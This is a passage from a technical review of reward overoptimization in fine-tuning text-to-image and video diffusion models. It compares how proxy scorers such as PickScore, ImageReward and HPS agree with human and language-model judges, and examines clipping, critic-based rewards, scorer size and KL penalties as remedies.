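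Liu and colleagues suggest that image quality probably appeared unharmed because PickScore overlaps with the other measures. Overlap could also explain why ratings rose in a similar run by Wang and colleagues even though bodies in the images were distorted. But even an entirely independent scorer would have missed the loss of variety. To detect it, experimenters have to generate several pictures for each prompt and compare them with one another, as DreamSim diversity does.

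People also miss the loss of diversity if they see only one picture from each model. They vote for the picture that looks better, so a collapsed model can win almost every vote.

### Testing scorers against people

A minimal test of a scorer is whether it gives high ratings to a generator tuned on the scorer's own choices. *Follow-Your-Preference* (2025) applied this test to image inpainting, in which a model fills in a missing part of a picture. Some scorers failed, and the researchers dropped them as judges. Passing proves little because a scorer can be consistently wrong, so comparisons with human labels are more informative.

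Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-Aware Reward Optimization for Fine-Tuning Text-to-Image Models*, built the benchmark TIA2 for this purpose. It has 550 prompts: 100 varied ones from existing collections, 150 that ask for a specific number of objects, such as "three deer", and 300 that combine two objects. Stable Diffusion 2.1 generated 50 pictures for each prompt, 27,500 in all. Three people labelled each picture as a good or bad match for its prompt, and by majority vote 42% were good.

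The table gives each scorer's AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen good picture gets a higher score than a randomly chosen bad one for the same prompt. Guessing would give 0.5.

| Scorer | Varied prompts | Counting | Two objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.671 | 0.595 | 0.717 |
| ImageReward | 0.761 | 0.657 | 0.774 |
| PickScore | 0.747 | 0.731 | 0.785 |

Training on human choices helped, since ImageReward and PickScore beat plain CLIP on every set. But even PickScore ranked the bad picture higher in more than a fifth of cases, and ImageReward did so in about a third of cases on the counting prompts.

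A second scorer sometimes shares the first one's errors, as two examples show. For "an apple and a deer", ImageReward gave the bad picture 1.45 and the good one 0.80, but PickScore ranked them correctly and could have exposed the mistake. For "a book and a teddy bear", CLIP, BLIP-2, ImageReward and PickScore all ranked the bad picture higher, so adding judges doesn't always help. Kim and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate disagreement between scorers and people, so the examples don't show how common shared errors are.

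TIA2 probably overstates how well the scorers judge tuned models. Its pictures come from an untuned generator, whereas tuning pushes a generator toward pictures that a scorer overrates. Its labels also record only whether a picture matches the prompt, so a malformed deer can still match a prompt that asks for a deer.

Hong and colleagues tested the kind of damage that TIA2 leaves out. They collected 202 pairs of pictures, each with a clean picture and a visibly flawed one for the same prompt. Typical flaws in their tuned models' pictures were duplicated limbs, bent tennis rackets and merged objects. They counted a tie between the two pictures as half correct.

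| Scorer | Clean picture higher | Tie | Flawed picture higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 65% |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
| DeQA | 104 | 0 | 98 | 51% |
| LAION aesthetic predictor | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42% |

With 202 pairs, guessing would score between 43% and 57% about 95% of the time, so HPS and DeQA were no better than guessing. The aesthetic predictor was slightly worse than guessing, which suggests that it sometimes rewards features that accompany the flaws, such as richer detail. DeQA rates distortions such as damaged texture, so it can miss an extra arm that is perfectly sharp.

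UnifiedReward gave both pictures the same score in 46% of pairs and scored the clean picture higher in 78% of the rest. Scores from a judge like this tend to stay flat as flaws accumulate, whereas the aesthetic predictor's scores may rise.

Hong and colleagues selected the pairs by hand and used the test to introduce their own flaw detector, ArtifactReward, so the percentages don't measure how often the rewards err on ordinary pictures. They also didn't test PickScore. But the same structural flaws appeared in their generators whichever reward they used, including HPS combined with an object detector. None of those rewards reliably penalized malformed objects, so judging a generator tuned on one of them with another probably wouldn't reveal the damage.

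### People and language models as judges

Human judgment is the closest thing to a gold reward for images. It has contradicted automatic scores mainly when researchers inspected the pictures themselves, as Wang and colleagues did with their PickScore run. In their formal evaluation, people compared 100 pairs of pictures, all from the GenEval and text-rendering runs. People clearly preferred the pictures made with the paper's fix to those made with the ordinary method, in agreement with the automatic gold ratings. They did not compare either set with pictures from the starting model.

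*HPSv3++* (2026) has a similar gap. It compares two versions of the generator Qwen-Image, tuned in the same way on the scorer HPSv3 and on the newer HPSv3++. Twelve people compared the results on 100 prompts and preferred the version tuned on HPSv3++ 77.5% of the time. The choice of proxy therefore made a large difference to human preferences, but the comparison doesn't show whether tuning on HPSv3 improved or damaged the generator.

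Because human votes are slow to collect, many researchers now ask a general language model that accepts images to choose the better picture. Yang and colleagues used GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Flash to rate images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large as they tuned it on their scorer, DiT-Reward. The proxy reward rose from −0.94 to 5.06, but both judges' ratings peaked earlier and then declined. At around step 1,020, the damage became obvious as faces turned rigid and frontal, spurious details accumulated and the pictures converged on a few styles. In this run on a preference scorer, the judges' ratings rose and fell as in the text results, whereas other preference scorers have often shown only a rise.

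A parallel run on HPSv3 produced visible damage at a similar stage, but with excessive saturation and contrast, whereas DiT-Reward led to muted colours and stray faces. The two scorers had learned from the same data, so their different foundations must have shaped their errors. Each could probably catch some of the other's mistakes.

The largest human test comes from Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*. Most of them work for Arena, a company that runs a public leaderboard on which users choose between pictures from two unnamed models. They tuned the generator FLUX.2-dev on several rewards at once, and its Elo rating rose by 69 points, from 1,133 to 1,202. By the usual Elo formula, a lead of 69 points means winning

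$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-69/400}}\approx 60\%$$

of votes against the starting model. Language-model judges put the final version's win rate at between 57% and 66%, depending on the judge and on which preference scorer was part of the reward. For a second generator, Ideogram 4, the human votes imply a win rate of 53%, while the language models gave between 53% and 62%. The automatic judges got the direction right in both cases but often overstated the gain.

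The same judges preferred models tuned on a single preference scorer much less often. When Ban and colleagues tuned FLUX.2-dev on PickScore alone, its pictures beat the starting model's 46% of the time according to Gemini-3.5-flash and 52% according to GPT-5.4. Both figures are for the best of five checkpoints, which Gemini chose. The tuned model's win rate for following the prompt, as judged by Gemini, was already below 50% and fell further with training. Ban and colleagues think a single overall score lets gains in attractiveness make up for missing content.

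This contrasts sharply with the uniformly higher ratings that Liu and colleagues reported after tuning on PickScore. The type of judge may be the reason, but the generator and the training method also differed. FLUX.2-dev is much newer and better than their generator, so tuning on PickScore may have had less room to improve it. Arena's users did not vote on the PickScore-only model, so there are no human votes to help settle that disagreement.

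Language models also make errors as judges, and their ratings don't always agree. For a model tuned only on Arena's preference scorer, the win rate was 51% with Gemini as judge and 42% with GPT-5.4, so the two judges ranked that model and the PickScore one in opposite orders. Using a language model as judge can also reintroduce overlap between training and evaluation. In the full method, Gemini models wrote the checklists that the generator learned to satisfy, and another Gemini model chose the checkpoints and judged the results. This may have inflated Gemini's ratings, which makes GPT-5.4 the safer judge of those runs.

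### When agreement is evidence of real improvement

Preference scorers can still be useful as judges, because they predict human choices on ordinary pictures. In the comparison by Yang and colleagues, PickScore matched the human choice on 80% of pairs from HPSv2's test set, which it was not trained on, and ImageReward did so on 74%.

Agreement between two such scorers is stronger evidence than one scorer's judgment if their errors are independent. Suppose each is right about 70% of image pairs. Both will be right 49% of the time and both wrong 9% of the time, so when they agree, they are right in 49 of 58 cases, or 84%. If they always make the same mistakes, the figure stays at 70%. Real scorers fall somewhere between. Averaging over thousands of prompts removes random errors but not a shared bias.

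Agreement between scorers is strongest as evidence early in tuning, when the pictures still resemble those on which people have checked the scorers. If scores from PickScore, ImageReward and a general language model all rise over the first few hundred steps, the most likely explanation is that the pictures have improved. The same agreement is weaker evidence later in tuning. PickScore and ImageReward were each about 15 percentage points less accurate on HPSv3's test set, which includes pictures from newer generators, than on HPSv2's. The pairs in HPSv3's set may also have been harder to judge, but a scorer's accuracy clearly doesn't carry over unchanged to new kinds of picture.

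A scorer can also reach high accuracy by rating appearance alone, regardless of whether the picture shows what the user requested. The LAION predictor doesn't take the prompt as input, yet it was right on 77% of pairs in HPSv2's test set, more than ImageReward.

What a rating means therefore depends on how the judge relates to the proxy:

| Judge | If its rating falls | If its rating does not fall |
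|---|---|---|
| Preference scorer, with another preference scorer as the proxy | Strong evidence of damage, because shared biases would have pushed the rating up | Weak evidence of safety, especially late in tuning |
| Preference scorer, with a rule-based proxy | Less appealing pictures, though perhaps only plainer ones | Fair evidence that general appearance has held up |
| Object detector or text reader | Requested content is missing or wrong | No information about appearance |
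| General language model that had no part in the reward | Good evidence of damage, particularly if a second model agrees | Moderate evidence of safety, though it may miss fine flaws |
| People choosing between single pictures | The pictures have become worse in the raters' eyes | The pictures have held up, but variety may have gone |
| Diversity measure for each prompt | Variety has been lost | Variety remains, whatever the quality |

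The lower ratings after tuning on GenEval are convincing evidence that the pictures got worse, because several scorers' ratings fell and the damage was visible. After tuning on PickScore, ratings from other preference scorers rose, but that doesn't establish whether the pictures improved.

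## What moves the point of decline?

In the text experiments, a larger proxy or more preference data raised the gold reward's peak, while the size of the language model made little difference. The image experiments don't locate the peak precisely enough to repeat those comparisons. Several change one factor and compare the tuned generators, and the training algorithm has had the clearest effect so far.

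### Larger scorers

In *RewardDance*, Wu, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained scorers with 1, 2, 4, 8 and 26 billion parameters. Each scorer is a vision-language model that compares a new picture with a reference picture for the same prompt, and the reward is the probability it gives to "yes, the new one is better". The reference pictures are the best of a batch from the untuned generator. Wu and colleagues tuned two generators, FLUX.1-dev and ByteDance's Seedream 3.0, with ReFL, which backpropagates through the scorer. People then scored each generator out of 100 by checking whether its pictures showed the key elements of 240 prompts.

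| Scorer size | Accuracy on held-out pairs from its own data | Accuracy on pairs from other datasets | FLUX.1-dev after tuning | Seedream 3.0 after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tuning | – | – | 67.0 | 74.1 |
| 1 billion | 64.7% | 69.1% | 70.7 | 74.9 |
| 2 billion | 69.4% | 69.6% | 72.4 | 75.3 |
| 4 billion | 65.4% | 71.9% | 72.2 | 79.5 |
| 8 billion | 74.9% | 71.9% | 73.0 | 81.6 |
| 26 billion | 78.4% | 80.9% | 73.6 | 84.8 |

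Tuning on the largest scorer gave the best result for both generators, which agrees with the text finding. The 1-billion-parameter scorer gave FLUX.1-dev more than half of its largest gain, but gave Seedream less than a tenth of its own. The type of scorer also mattered. An 8-billion-parameter scorer of the older kind, which rates each picture separately with a single number, brought FLUX.1-dev only to 70.8, about the same as the 1-billion-parameter scorer in the table.

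These human scores don't show whether a larger scorer delays the decline. Each was measured only once, after tuning, so a higher score could come from a later peak or from a scorer that gives better guidance from the start.

Wu and colleagues looked for reward hacking by tracking the variance of the rewards over a sliding window of 1,000 training iterations. They treated low variance as a sign that the generator had settled on uniform, high-scoring pictures. Late in training, the variance had almost vanished with the 1- and 2-billion-parameter scorers but remained high with the 26-billion-parameter scorer. They concluded that larger scorers are harder to hack.

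Low variance can have other causes, though. A probability with an average of $m$ has a variance of at most $m(1-m)$. This limit is 0.25 when the average reward is 0.5 but only 0.0475 when it is 0.95, so the spread must shrink as the generator approaches the maximum reward, whether it does so by exploiting the scorer or by making better pictures. A larger scorer may simply be harder to score highly on. The variance also comes from the proxy, so it cannot replace an independent check.

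*SoliReward* (Lian, Zhong et al., 2025) compared video scorers with 1, 8 and 14 billion parameters on clips from generators that had not supplied the training data. Accuracy at spotting deformed subjects and impossible physics rose from 77.7% to 81.4% between 1 and 8 billion parameters, then only to 81.7% at 14 billion. Accuracy at judging whether a clip matched its prompt rose from 58.5% to 63.5%, then to 65.3%. Most of the improvement came between 1 and 8 billion parameters. In the RewardDance experiments, by contrast, accuracy on other datasets rose most between 8 and 26 billion.

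Neither RewardDance nor Lian and colleagues produced a scaling law like the one for text. Gao and colleagues fitted a gold-reward curve for each proxy size and described how the coefficients changed. RewardDance has only one human score for each scorer. Lian and colleagues measured their scorers' accuracy at each size but did not compare generators tuned on scorers of different sizes.

### Preference data and generator size

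The evidence on data is indirect. When the scorer grew from 8 to 14 billion parameters, the average gap between its scores for good and bad clips from unfamiliar generators shrank from 5.51 to 5.19 for deformity and physics, and from 0.92 to 0.71 for prompt matching. Lian and colleagues suspect that the largest scorer overfitted because it had too little data, but they did not test this by varying the amount of data.

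They did vary the kind of comparison. Their annotators marked each clip as a pass or a fail. Ordinary preference training pairs a pass with a fail and widens the gap between their scores, but it places no limit on the gaps among clips that passed. A scorer can therefore give a few of them extreme scores for some irrelevant feature, which the generator then learns to copy. Lian and colleagues added pairs in which both clips had passed, with the loss

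$$-\tfrac12\ln\sigma(\Delta r)-\tfrac12\ln\sigma(-\Delta r)$$

Here $\Delta r$ is the difference between the two scores and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The loss is smallest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal, and reaches 1.55 when they differ by 3 points.

The extra pairs raised the scorer's accuracy only slightly, from 77.6% to 78.3%, but they had a large effect on tuning. On a separate test of how faithfully videos depict people, the untuned generator scored 0.843. Tuning on the ordinary scorer raised this to 0.869, and tuning on the scorer trained with the extra pairs raised it to 0.900.

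The video result is evidence that equally accurate visual scorers can differ in how well they withstand optimization, contrary to what Gao and colleagues suggested for text proxies. However, it comes from a few runs and shows no decline. The RewardDance figures also suggest that accuracy is an incomplete guide. On held-out pairs from its own data, the 4-billion-parameter scorer was less accurate than the 2-billion-parameter one, yet it produced a much better Seedream model. Accuracy on other datasets predicted Seedream's quality better, but it was the same at 4 and 8 billion parameters even though Seedream's score rose by two points.

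Evidence on generator size is mixed. Wu and colleagues also tuned Seedream 3.0 Lite, which has about a fifth of the full model's parameters. Replacing the 8-billion-parameter scorer with the 26-billion-parameter one raised the small generator's score by 1.8 points, from 65.5 to 67.3, and the full model's by 3.2 points. In Hong and colleagues' experiments, however, the smaller Janus-Pro model gained more from tuning on HPS. None of these comparisons measured how far each generator could drift before its gold reward fell.

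### How clipping can fail

GRPO-Guard (Wang et al.) traces much of the overoptimization in Flow-GRPO to a safety mechanism that works for language models but not for image generators. Flow-GRPO generates a batch of pictures and then updates the model's weights several times on that batch. After the first update, the weights differ from those that produced the pictures, so training scales each denoising step's contribution by its importance ratio, which is the step's probability under the new weights divided by its probability under the old ones.

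Clipping uses this ratio to limit each round of updates. If a picture scored above its group's average, training makes its steps more likely, but a step stops contributing to the update once its ratio exceeds $1+\epsilon$. If the picture scored below average, training makes its steps less likely, and a step stops contributing once its ratio falls below $1-\epsilon$. The two limits are meant to restrain increases and decreases in likelihood equally.

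For an image generator, both probabilities come from bell curves with the same spread, $\sigma_t\sqrt{\Delta t}$. Let $\Delta\mu$ be the distance that the update has moved the centre, and $\xi$ the random noise that the sampler drew. The logarithm of the ratio is then

$$\ln r_t=\frac{\Delta\mu\cdot\xi}{\sigma_t\sqrt{\Delta t}}-\frac{\|\Delta\mu\|^2}{2\sigma_t^2\Delta t}$$

The first term averages to zero because the noise is equally likely to point in any direction. The average log-ratio is therefore the second term, $-\|\Delta\mu\|^2/(2\sigma_t^2\Delta t)$, which is never positive. It is the negative of the KL divergence between the old and new versions of the step.

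Tiny changes to each number in a picture's distribution can add up to a large change in the ratio. A Stable Diffusion 3.5 picture has 65,536 numbers. If an update moves the centre for each one by 1% of the noise's standard deviation, the log-ratio has a mean of −3.3 and a standard deviation of 2.6, and only about 10% of ratios exceed 1. If the centres move by 0.1% instead, about 45% do.

*λ-Controlled GRPO* (Wang, Priye and colleagues, 2026), from a separate group, refines this account. It shows that the true ratio still averages exactly 1, because a few very large ratios balance the many small ones. But Flow-GRPO's code averages the log-probability over all the numbers in the picture instead of summing it, which removes the very large ratios and leaves the average below 1. In the example, the averaged log-ratio has a mean of −0.00005 and a standard deviation of 0.00004. With the clipping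 range of 0.0001 used in the GRPO-Guard experiments, about one step in 10 would fall below the lower limit, but only one in 16,000 would exceed the upper one.

Measurements support this. *λ-Controlled GRPO* predicted an average log-ratio of −0.0027 at the last step in a small test model, and measured the same value. Wang and colleagues recorded clipping in a Flow-GRPO run and found no ratios above the upper limit but many below the lower one, all at the final denoising step. Clipping therefore limited some updates against below-average pictures but none in favour of above-average ones.

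GRPO-Guard adds the missing term back and rescales the result:

$$\ln\hat r_t=\sigma_t\sqrt{\Delta t}\left(\ln r_t+\frac{\|\Delta\mu\|^2}{2\sigma_t^2\Delta t}\right)=\Delta\mu\cdot\xi$$

The corrected log-ratio averages zero, and its spread no longer depends directly on the sampler's noise level. GRPO-Guard also divides each step's loss by $\Delta t$, because update sizes varied about 20-fold between denoising steps. Together, these changes reduce the variation to about 2.5-fold.

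The table compares the ordinary runs described earlier to corrected runs with the same number of training steps. The gold score is again the average of three scorers' ratings, with the starting model set at 1.00.

| Generator and proxy | Proxy score, ordinary | Proxy score, corrected | Gold score, ordinary | Gold score, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5, text rendering | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
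| Stable Diffusion 3.5, GenEval | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5, PickScore | 23.1 | 23.3 | 1.16 | 1.20 |
| FLUX.1-dev, text rendering | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 1.02 |
| FLUX.1-dev, GenEval | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

The correction raised the gold score in every run with almost no loss in the proxy score. It also preserved GenEval accuracy, which the gold scorers don't measure directly. After tuning on text rendering, Stable Diffusion's GenEval accuracy was 0.65 with the correction and 0.52 without it, compared with 0.63 before tuning.

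The corrected Stable Diffusion runs differed in learning rate as well as clipping. They used a rate of 0.0001 instead of 0.0003, which may itself have reduced the damage. An ablation on text rendering gives better evidence about the cause. Correcting the mean alone made the gold score fall much less. Equalizing the spread as well helped further, but slightly slowed the rise in text accuracy.

Faulty clipping cannot explain all overoptimization. *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models* (2026) points out that if developers generate new pictures for every update, the old and new models are identical, so the ratio is always 1 and clipping does nothing. A flawed scorer can still cause overoptimization in that case. Wang and colleagues also say their method cannot remove hacking caused by flaws in the scorer, and their corrected GenEval and text-rendering runs on Stable Diffusion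 both ended below 1.00.

Ping, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Flow-DPPO* that recentring the ratios leaves the underlying problem unsolved, because each ratio depends on one random draw of noise and so is a poor measure of how far the model has moved. If a step's true divergence is 0.02 nats, the log-ratio has a mean of −0.02 but a standard deviation of 0.2, so the algorithm chooses which steps to clip largely at random. Flow-DPPO instead calculates each step's divergence exactly from the two centres. It blocks an update only if the divergence is already above a threshold and the update would increase it. In the sample pictures from FLUX.1-dev, this damaged image quality less than GRPO-Guard did.

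### Rewarding each step separately

An earlier attempt to delay the decline concerned how the reward reaches each denoising step. DDPO uses the finished picture's score for every step. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models*, suspected that this leads the generator to overfit the score, and proposed TDPO (temporal diffusion policy optimization). A small network, the critic, predicts the final score from the partly denoised picture, and the step's reward is the difference between the actual score and the prediction:

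$$\mathcal T(x_t,c)=R(x_0,c)-\mathcal R_\phi(x_t,c)$$

In TDPO, if the critic predicts an aesthetic score of 6.0 from a half-finished picture and the finished picture scores 6.5, the next denoising step earns 0.5. TDPO also updates the weights after every step, or 100 times per round of sampling, compared with twice in the standard version of DDPO.

Zhang and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 on the aesthetic predictor, HPSv2 and PickScore in separate runs, and plotted a second scorer's rating against the proxy reward. In all three comparisons, TDPO received higher ratings from the second scorer than DDPO and AlignProp did. The most informative comparison used ImageReward to rate models tuned on the aesthetic predictor, because the other two paired PickScore with HPSv2, and those scorers are likely to share errors.

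When Zhang and colleagues ran DDPO with 100 updates per round, the proxy reward rose faster but overoptimization got worse. Frequent updates alone therefore don't explain TDPO's advantage, and the critic must account for at least part of it.

It is less clear why the critic helps, because its prediction does not change the average direction of the policy gradient. The prediction depends only on the picture before the step, so it contributes

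$$\mathcal R_\phi(x_t,c)\;\nabla_\theta\!\int p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)\,dx_{t-1}=0$$

The integral is always 1, so its gradient is zero. Apart from the effects of clipping, the critic can only make the updates less noisy. TDPO may therefore reach a given score with less random drift, but it still optimizes the same flawed reward.

*Explore or Converge?* (2026) also attributes reward hacking to treating all denoising steps alike. Many newer methods assign credit to individual steps, but the results listed for them in *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (Liu, He and Li, 2026) are mostly higher benchmark scores and faster training, neither of which shows that the gold reward declines later. One of these methods, TempFlow-GRPO, changes how much each step counts. In the GRPO-Guard ablation, its weighting sped up learning but also made the decline start considerably earlier.

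Zhang and colleagues reduced overoptimization further by resetting the critic's active neurons (those that produced any output) at regular intervals. Resetting the dormant neurons, which produced no output, made overoptimization worse, as did resetting all the neurons. They suggest that active neurons overfit the earliest training pictures and dormant ones limit overfitting. The experiments show that the choice of neurons matters but don't directly test this explanation.

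### Does backpropagation exploit the scorer more?

Methods such as DRaFT and ReFL follow the scorer's pixel-by-pixel gradient. Neural networks are often sensitive to small, meaningless changes in an image, so these methods could directly exploit the scorer's flaws. *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2026) treats reward hacking as a weakness of this kind. Its method smooths the reward by slightly altering both the images and the scorer's weights during training.

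Policy gradients use only the score, and the sampler's noise smooths out fine irregularities in the score. Suppose the reward contains a small ripple, $A\sin(kx)$, unrelated to quality. Averaging over noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ multiplies the ripple by $e^{-k^2\sigma^2/2}$. If the ripple's wavelength is twice the noise's standard deviation, less than 1% of the ripple remains.

However, backpropagation benefits from the same smoothing if it uses the same noisy sampler, because

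$$\mathbb E\big[\nabla r(x+\sigma\xi)\big]=\nabla\,\mathbb E\big[r(x+\sigma\xi)\big]=\frac1\sigma\,\mathbb E\big[r(x+\sigma\xi)\,\xi\big]$$

The left expression is the average gradient from backpropagation, and the right expression is the average policy gradient. *ReDiF* (2025) makes this point about whole denoising sequences. But backpropagation follows the scorer's gradient exactly in every sample, including any misleading part, whereas a policy gradient follows it only on average and with clipped updates. *ReDiF* adds that policy gradients are not immune to exploitation.

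*Reward Score Matching* (Lee, Chang and colleagues, 2026) shows that policy gradient and backpropagation methods estimate the same ideal correction to the denoising network. Policy gradients that score the finished picture give unbiased but noisy estimates. Many backpropagation methods instead score a prediction of the finished picture. This makes their estimates badly biased in the early steps, when the image is mostly noise, so they concentrate on the later steps. That could push them towards changes in colour and texture, though Lee and colleagues did not test this. Their redesigned methods raised rewards faster without drifting much more for a given reward, but did not eliminate reward hacking.

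The experiments don't settle whether access to the scorer's gradient makes overoptimization worse. Zhang and colleagues describe policy-gradient methods as less prone to overoptimization than backpropagation, though they need more samples. But when they compared pictures with aesthetic scores near 7, those from both DDPO, a policy-gradient method, and AlignProp, which uses backpropagation, had converged on similar styles, backgrounds and sunlight. *RewardDance* shows that backpropagation need not do harm, since its best Seedream model gained 10.7 points from human raters after tuning with ReFL, which also uses backpropagation. The quality of the scorer may matter more than access to its gradient.

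A fair test would use the same scorer and the same noisy sampler for both methods, then compare gold rewards at equal proxy rewards. *ReDiF* compares them with the same reward, starting model and budget, but its backpropagation runs use a deterministic sampler and pass gradients through only some of the sampling steps. Those choices could explain any difference in the results.

### The same proxy score can hide different damage

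When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward for text, reinforcement learning and best-of-n gave broadly similar curves, so a developer could make a reasonable estimate of the gold reward from the proxy reward. The GRPO-Guard results show that such an estimate can be wrong for images. Two Stable Diffusion models had almost the same proxy reward, measured as text-rendering accuracy, but one had lost 12% of its gold score and the other only 1%.

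The type of proxy probably explains much of the contrast. The proxies in the text scaling experiments had the same target as the gold model, whereas a reward model that reads the text in an image gives the same score to a sign in a detailed street and a sign on a blank background. Many different generators can therefore earn the same score, and the training algorithm influences which one results. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that hacking is typically more severe with rule-based rewards than with preference scorers, and can start very early in training.

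The PickScore runs look more like the text results. Ordinary Flow-GRPO raised PickScore by 1.6 points and the gold score by 0.16, or 0.10 per PickScore point. At that rate, the corrected run's PickScore of 23.3 would give a gold score of 1.18, close to the measured 1.20. The two algorithms may therefore have followed nearly the same curve when the proxy was a preference scorer, at least as measured by other preference scorers.

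Rule-based scores also have a maximum, which makes end-of-run comparisons harder to interpret. If the ordinary run got close to the maximum sooner, it spent longer drifting at almost the same score. Comparing the first checkpoint from each run to reach a given score would separate the damage done before reaching that score from the damage done after.

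## Does a KL penalty do more than slow training?

The most common remedy for overoptimization is a KL penalty, which discourages the model from drifting away from the reference model. If the penalty only slowed training, a developer could drop it and stop earlier instead. Gao and colleagues found that it did little more than slow training for text, but Liu and colleagues, using Flow-GRPO, concluded that it does more for images.

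### Opposite conclusions for text and images

Gao and colleagues tuned a language model with PPO under several penalty weights, against a proxy reward model with 1.2 billion parameters. When they plotted gold reward against KL divergence, every run followed the same curve. The penalty only made a run settle earlier on that curve, at a point an unpenalized run could have reached by stopping early. At a given KL divergence, the penalty raised the proxy reward but not the gold reward, which widened the gap between them.

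They warn that this result may be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters. PPO's built-in limit on the size of each update seemed to reduce overoptimization more than the explicit penalty did, and they don't know why.

Liu and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with and without a penalty, using a weight of 0.04 for GenEval and text rendering.

| Score | Starting model | GenEval, no penalty | GenEval, penalty | Text rendering, no penalty | Text rendering, penalty |
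|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy reward | 0.63 (GenEval), 0.59 (text) | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| DeQA | 4.07 | 2.77 | 4.01 | 3.66 | 4.06 |
| ImageReward | 0.87 | 0.44 | 1.03 | 0.58 | 0.95 |
| PickScore | 22.34 | 21.16 | 22.37 | 21.79 | 22.44 |

The penalty barely lowered the proxy reward and prevented nearly all the damage. By ImageReward's formula, the penalized model's lead of 0.59 points on GenEval means a person would choose its picture 64% of the time. The penalized runs took longer to reach these scores, and some prompts still produced hacked pictures. Liu and colleagues conclude that a penalty is not equivalent to early stopping.

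### Same drift or same score

The two results are compatible, because Gao and colleagues compared runs at the same KL divergence and Liu and colleagues compared them at the same proxy score. In the text experiments, a penalized run needed less drift to reach a given proxy reward. Take the earlier illustrative curve for reinforcement learning, with α = 0.56, β = 0.2 and a peak at d = 6.05. Suppose an unpenalized run reaches some proxy reward at d = 10, where the gold gain is 0.99, and a penalized run reaches it at d = 8, where the gain is 1.15. The penalized model is better at that proxy reward, although both models lie on the same curve. Before the peak, the penalized model would be worse, since the gain is 1.02 at d = 3 and 1.13 at d = 4.

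The practical value of a KL penalty depends on whether the developer wants a high proxy score for its own sake. In the text experiments, the only aim was a high gold reward, and stopping an unpenalized run at its peak gave as much of it as any penalty did. A developer who tunes on GenEval wants images that contain the right objects and also look good. Stopping early preserves image quality but limits accuracy. A penalty is useful if it gives a combination of the two that no checkpoint of the unpenalized run can match.

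Rule-based rewards leave plenty of room for such combinations. Suppose 63% of the reference model's pictures pass a test, and tuning raises the share to 95% without changing anything else about the passing or failing pictures. The KL divergence is then

$$0.95\ln\frac{0.95}{0.63}+0.05\ln\frac{0.05}{0.37}\approx0.29\text{ nats}$$

For a hard prompt that the reference model gets right only 5% of the time, a model must drift at least 2.65 nats to reach 95%. The passing pictures from a model that drifts only this far look exactly as good as before. Any further drift is unnecessary for the score and may damage qualities the test doesn't measure, so a penalty can remove it without lowering accuracy. In the text experiments, the proxy and gold models had the same target, so drift that left the proxy reward unchanged probably had little effect on the gold reward either.

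The figures from Liu and colleagues don't fully show that the penalty beats early stopping, because they cover only the finished model for each setting. The unpenalized model may have reached 0.95 well before its run ended, with much of the damage occurring afterwards. Passaro and colleagues avoided this problem by evaluating the first checkpoint to reach a given score. They tuned the same generator with RAM (reinforce adjoint matching), which trains the model on its own pictures and gives more weight to those with higher rewards. Its penalty is the squared difference between the tuned and reference velocities. The table shows averages over three random seeds, with Fréchet distance measured from the starting model's pictures. Training times are relative to the run with a penalty weight of 2 on the same task.

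| Proxy and threshold | Penalty weight | Fréchet distance | DreamSim diversity | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval, 0.95 | 1 | 133 | 0.163 | 1.1 |
| | 2 | 117 | 0.170 | 1 |
| | 3 | 113 | 0.184 | 1.3 |
| | 4 | threshold not reached | – | – |
| Text rendering, 0.96 | 2 | 219 | 0.128 | 1 |
| | 3 | threshold not reached | – | – |
| | 4 | 138 | 0.185 | 1.85 |
| | 5 | 137 | 0.192 | 2.05 |
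| | 6 | threshold not reached | – | – |

At the same text-rendering score, raising the KL weight from 2 to 4 cut drift by more than a third and increased diversity by 45%. Choosing a different checkpoint could not have produced this difference, because each model is the earliest checkpoint in its run to reach that score. The penalty therefore does more than slow training, at least for drift and diversity. The sweep has no run without a penalty, and it does not show whether the gold reward would also have been higher.

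*dFlowGRPO* (Wan, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) includes a comparison in which the KL penalty did not slow training. The paper tunes FUDOKI, a generator that represents a picture as 576 discrete tokens and refines them over several steps. GenEval accuracy rose along similar curves with a penalty weight of 0.01 and with no penalty, reaching 0.93 after 3,300 steps in both runs. The penalized model scored better on most of the other rewards, and slower training can't explain the difference because both runs reached the same proxy score in the same number of steps. However, this is only one pair of runs, and there was little damage to prevent, since even the unpenalized model improved on five other rewards and lost only slightly on the aesthetic score.

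### How strong should the penalty be?

In the RAM results, the KL penalty was useful only over a limited range of weights. A weight of 3 reduced drift on GenEval, but a weight of 4 kept the model from reaching 0.95. Even at 3, diversity was 39% below the starting model's 0.302.

*GARDO* reports a similar trade-off for counting. In its experiment, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium was trained on prompts for one to nine objects and also tested on ten. Every tuned model was trained for 2,000 steps.

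| Penalty weight | Accuracy, one to nine objects | Accuracy, ten objects |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.28 | 0.01 |
| 0.04 | 0.41 | 0.09 |
| 0.01 | 0.56 | 0.27 |
| 0 | 0.77 | 0.28 |

With a KL weight of 0.04, the model learned to do little that the starting model couldn't. A weight of 0.01 slowed progress on the trained range but hardly affected the model's ability to draw ten objects. Because the runs had equal numbers of steps, we can't tell from these results whether a run was only slower or had reached its limit.

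Another experiment in the same paper used a longer penalized run with DiffusionNFT, an algorithm that adjusts the velocity directly instead of calculating the probability of each denoising step.

| Run | GenEval | ImageReward | HPSv3 | PickScore |
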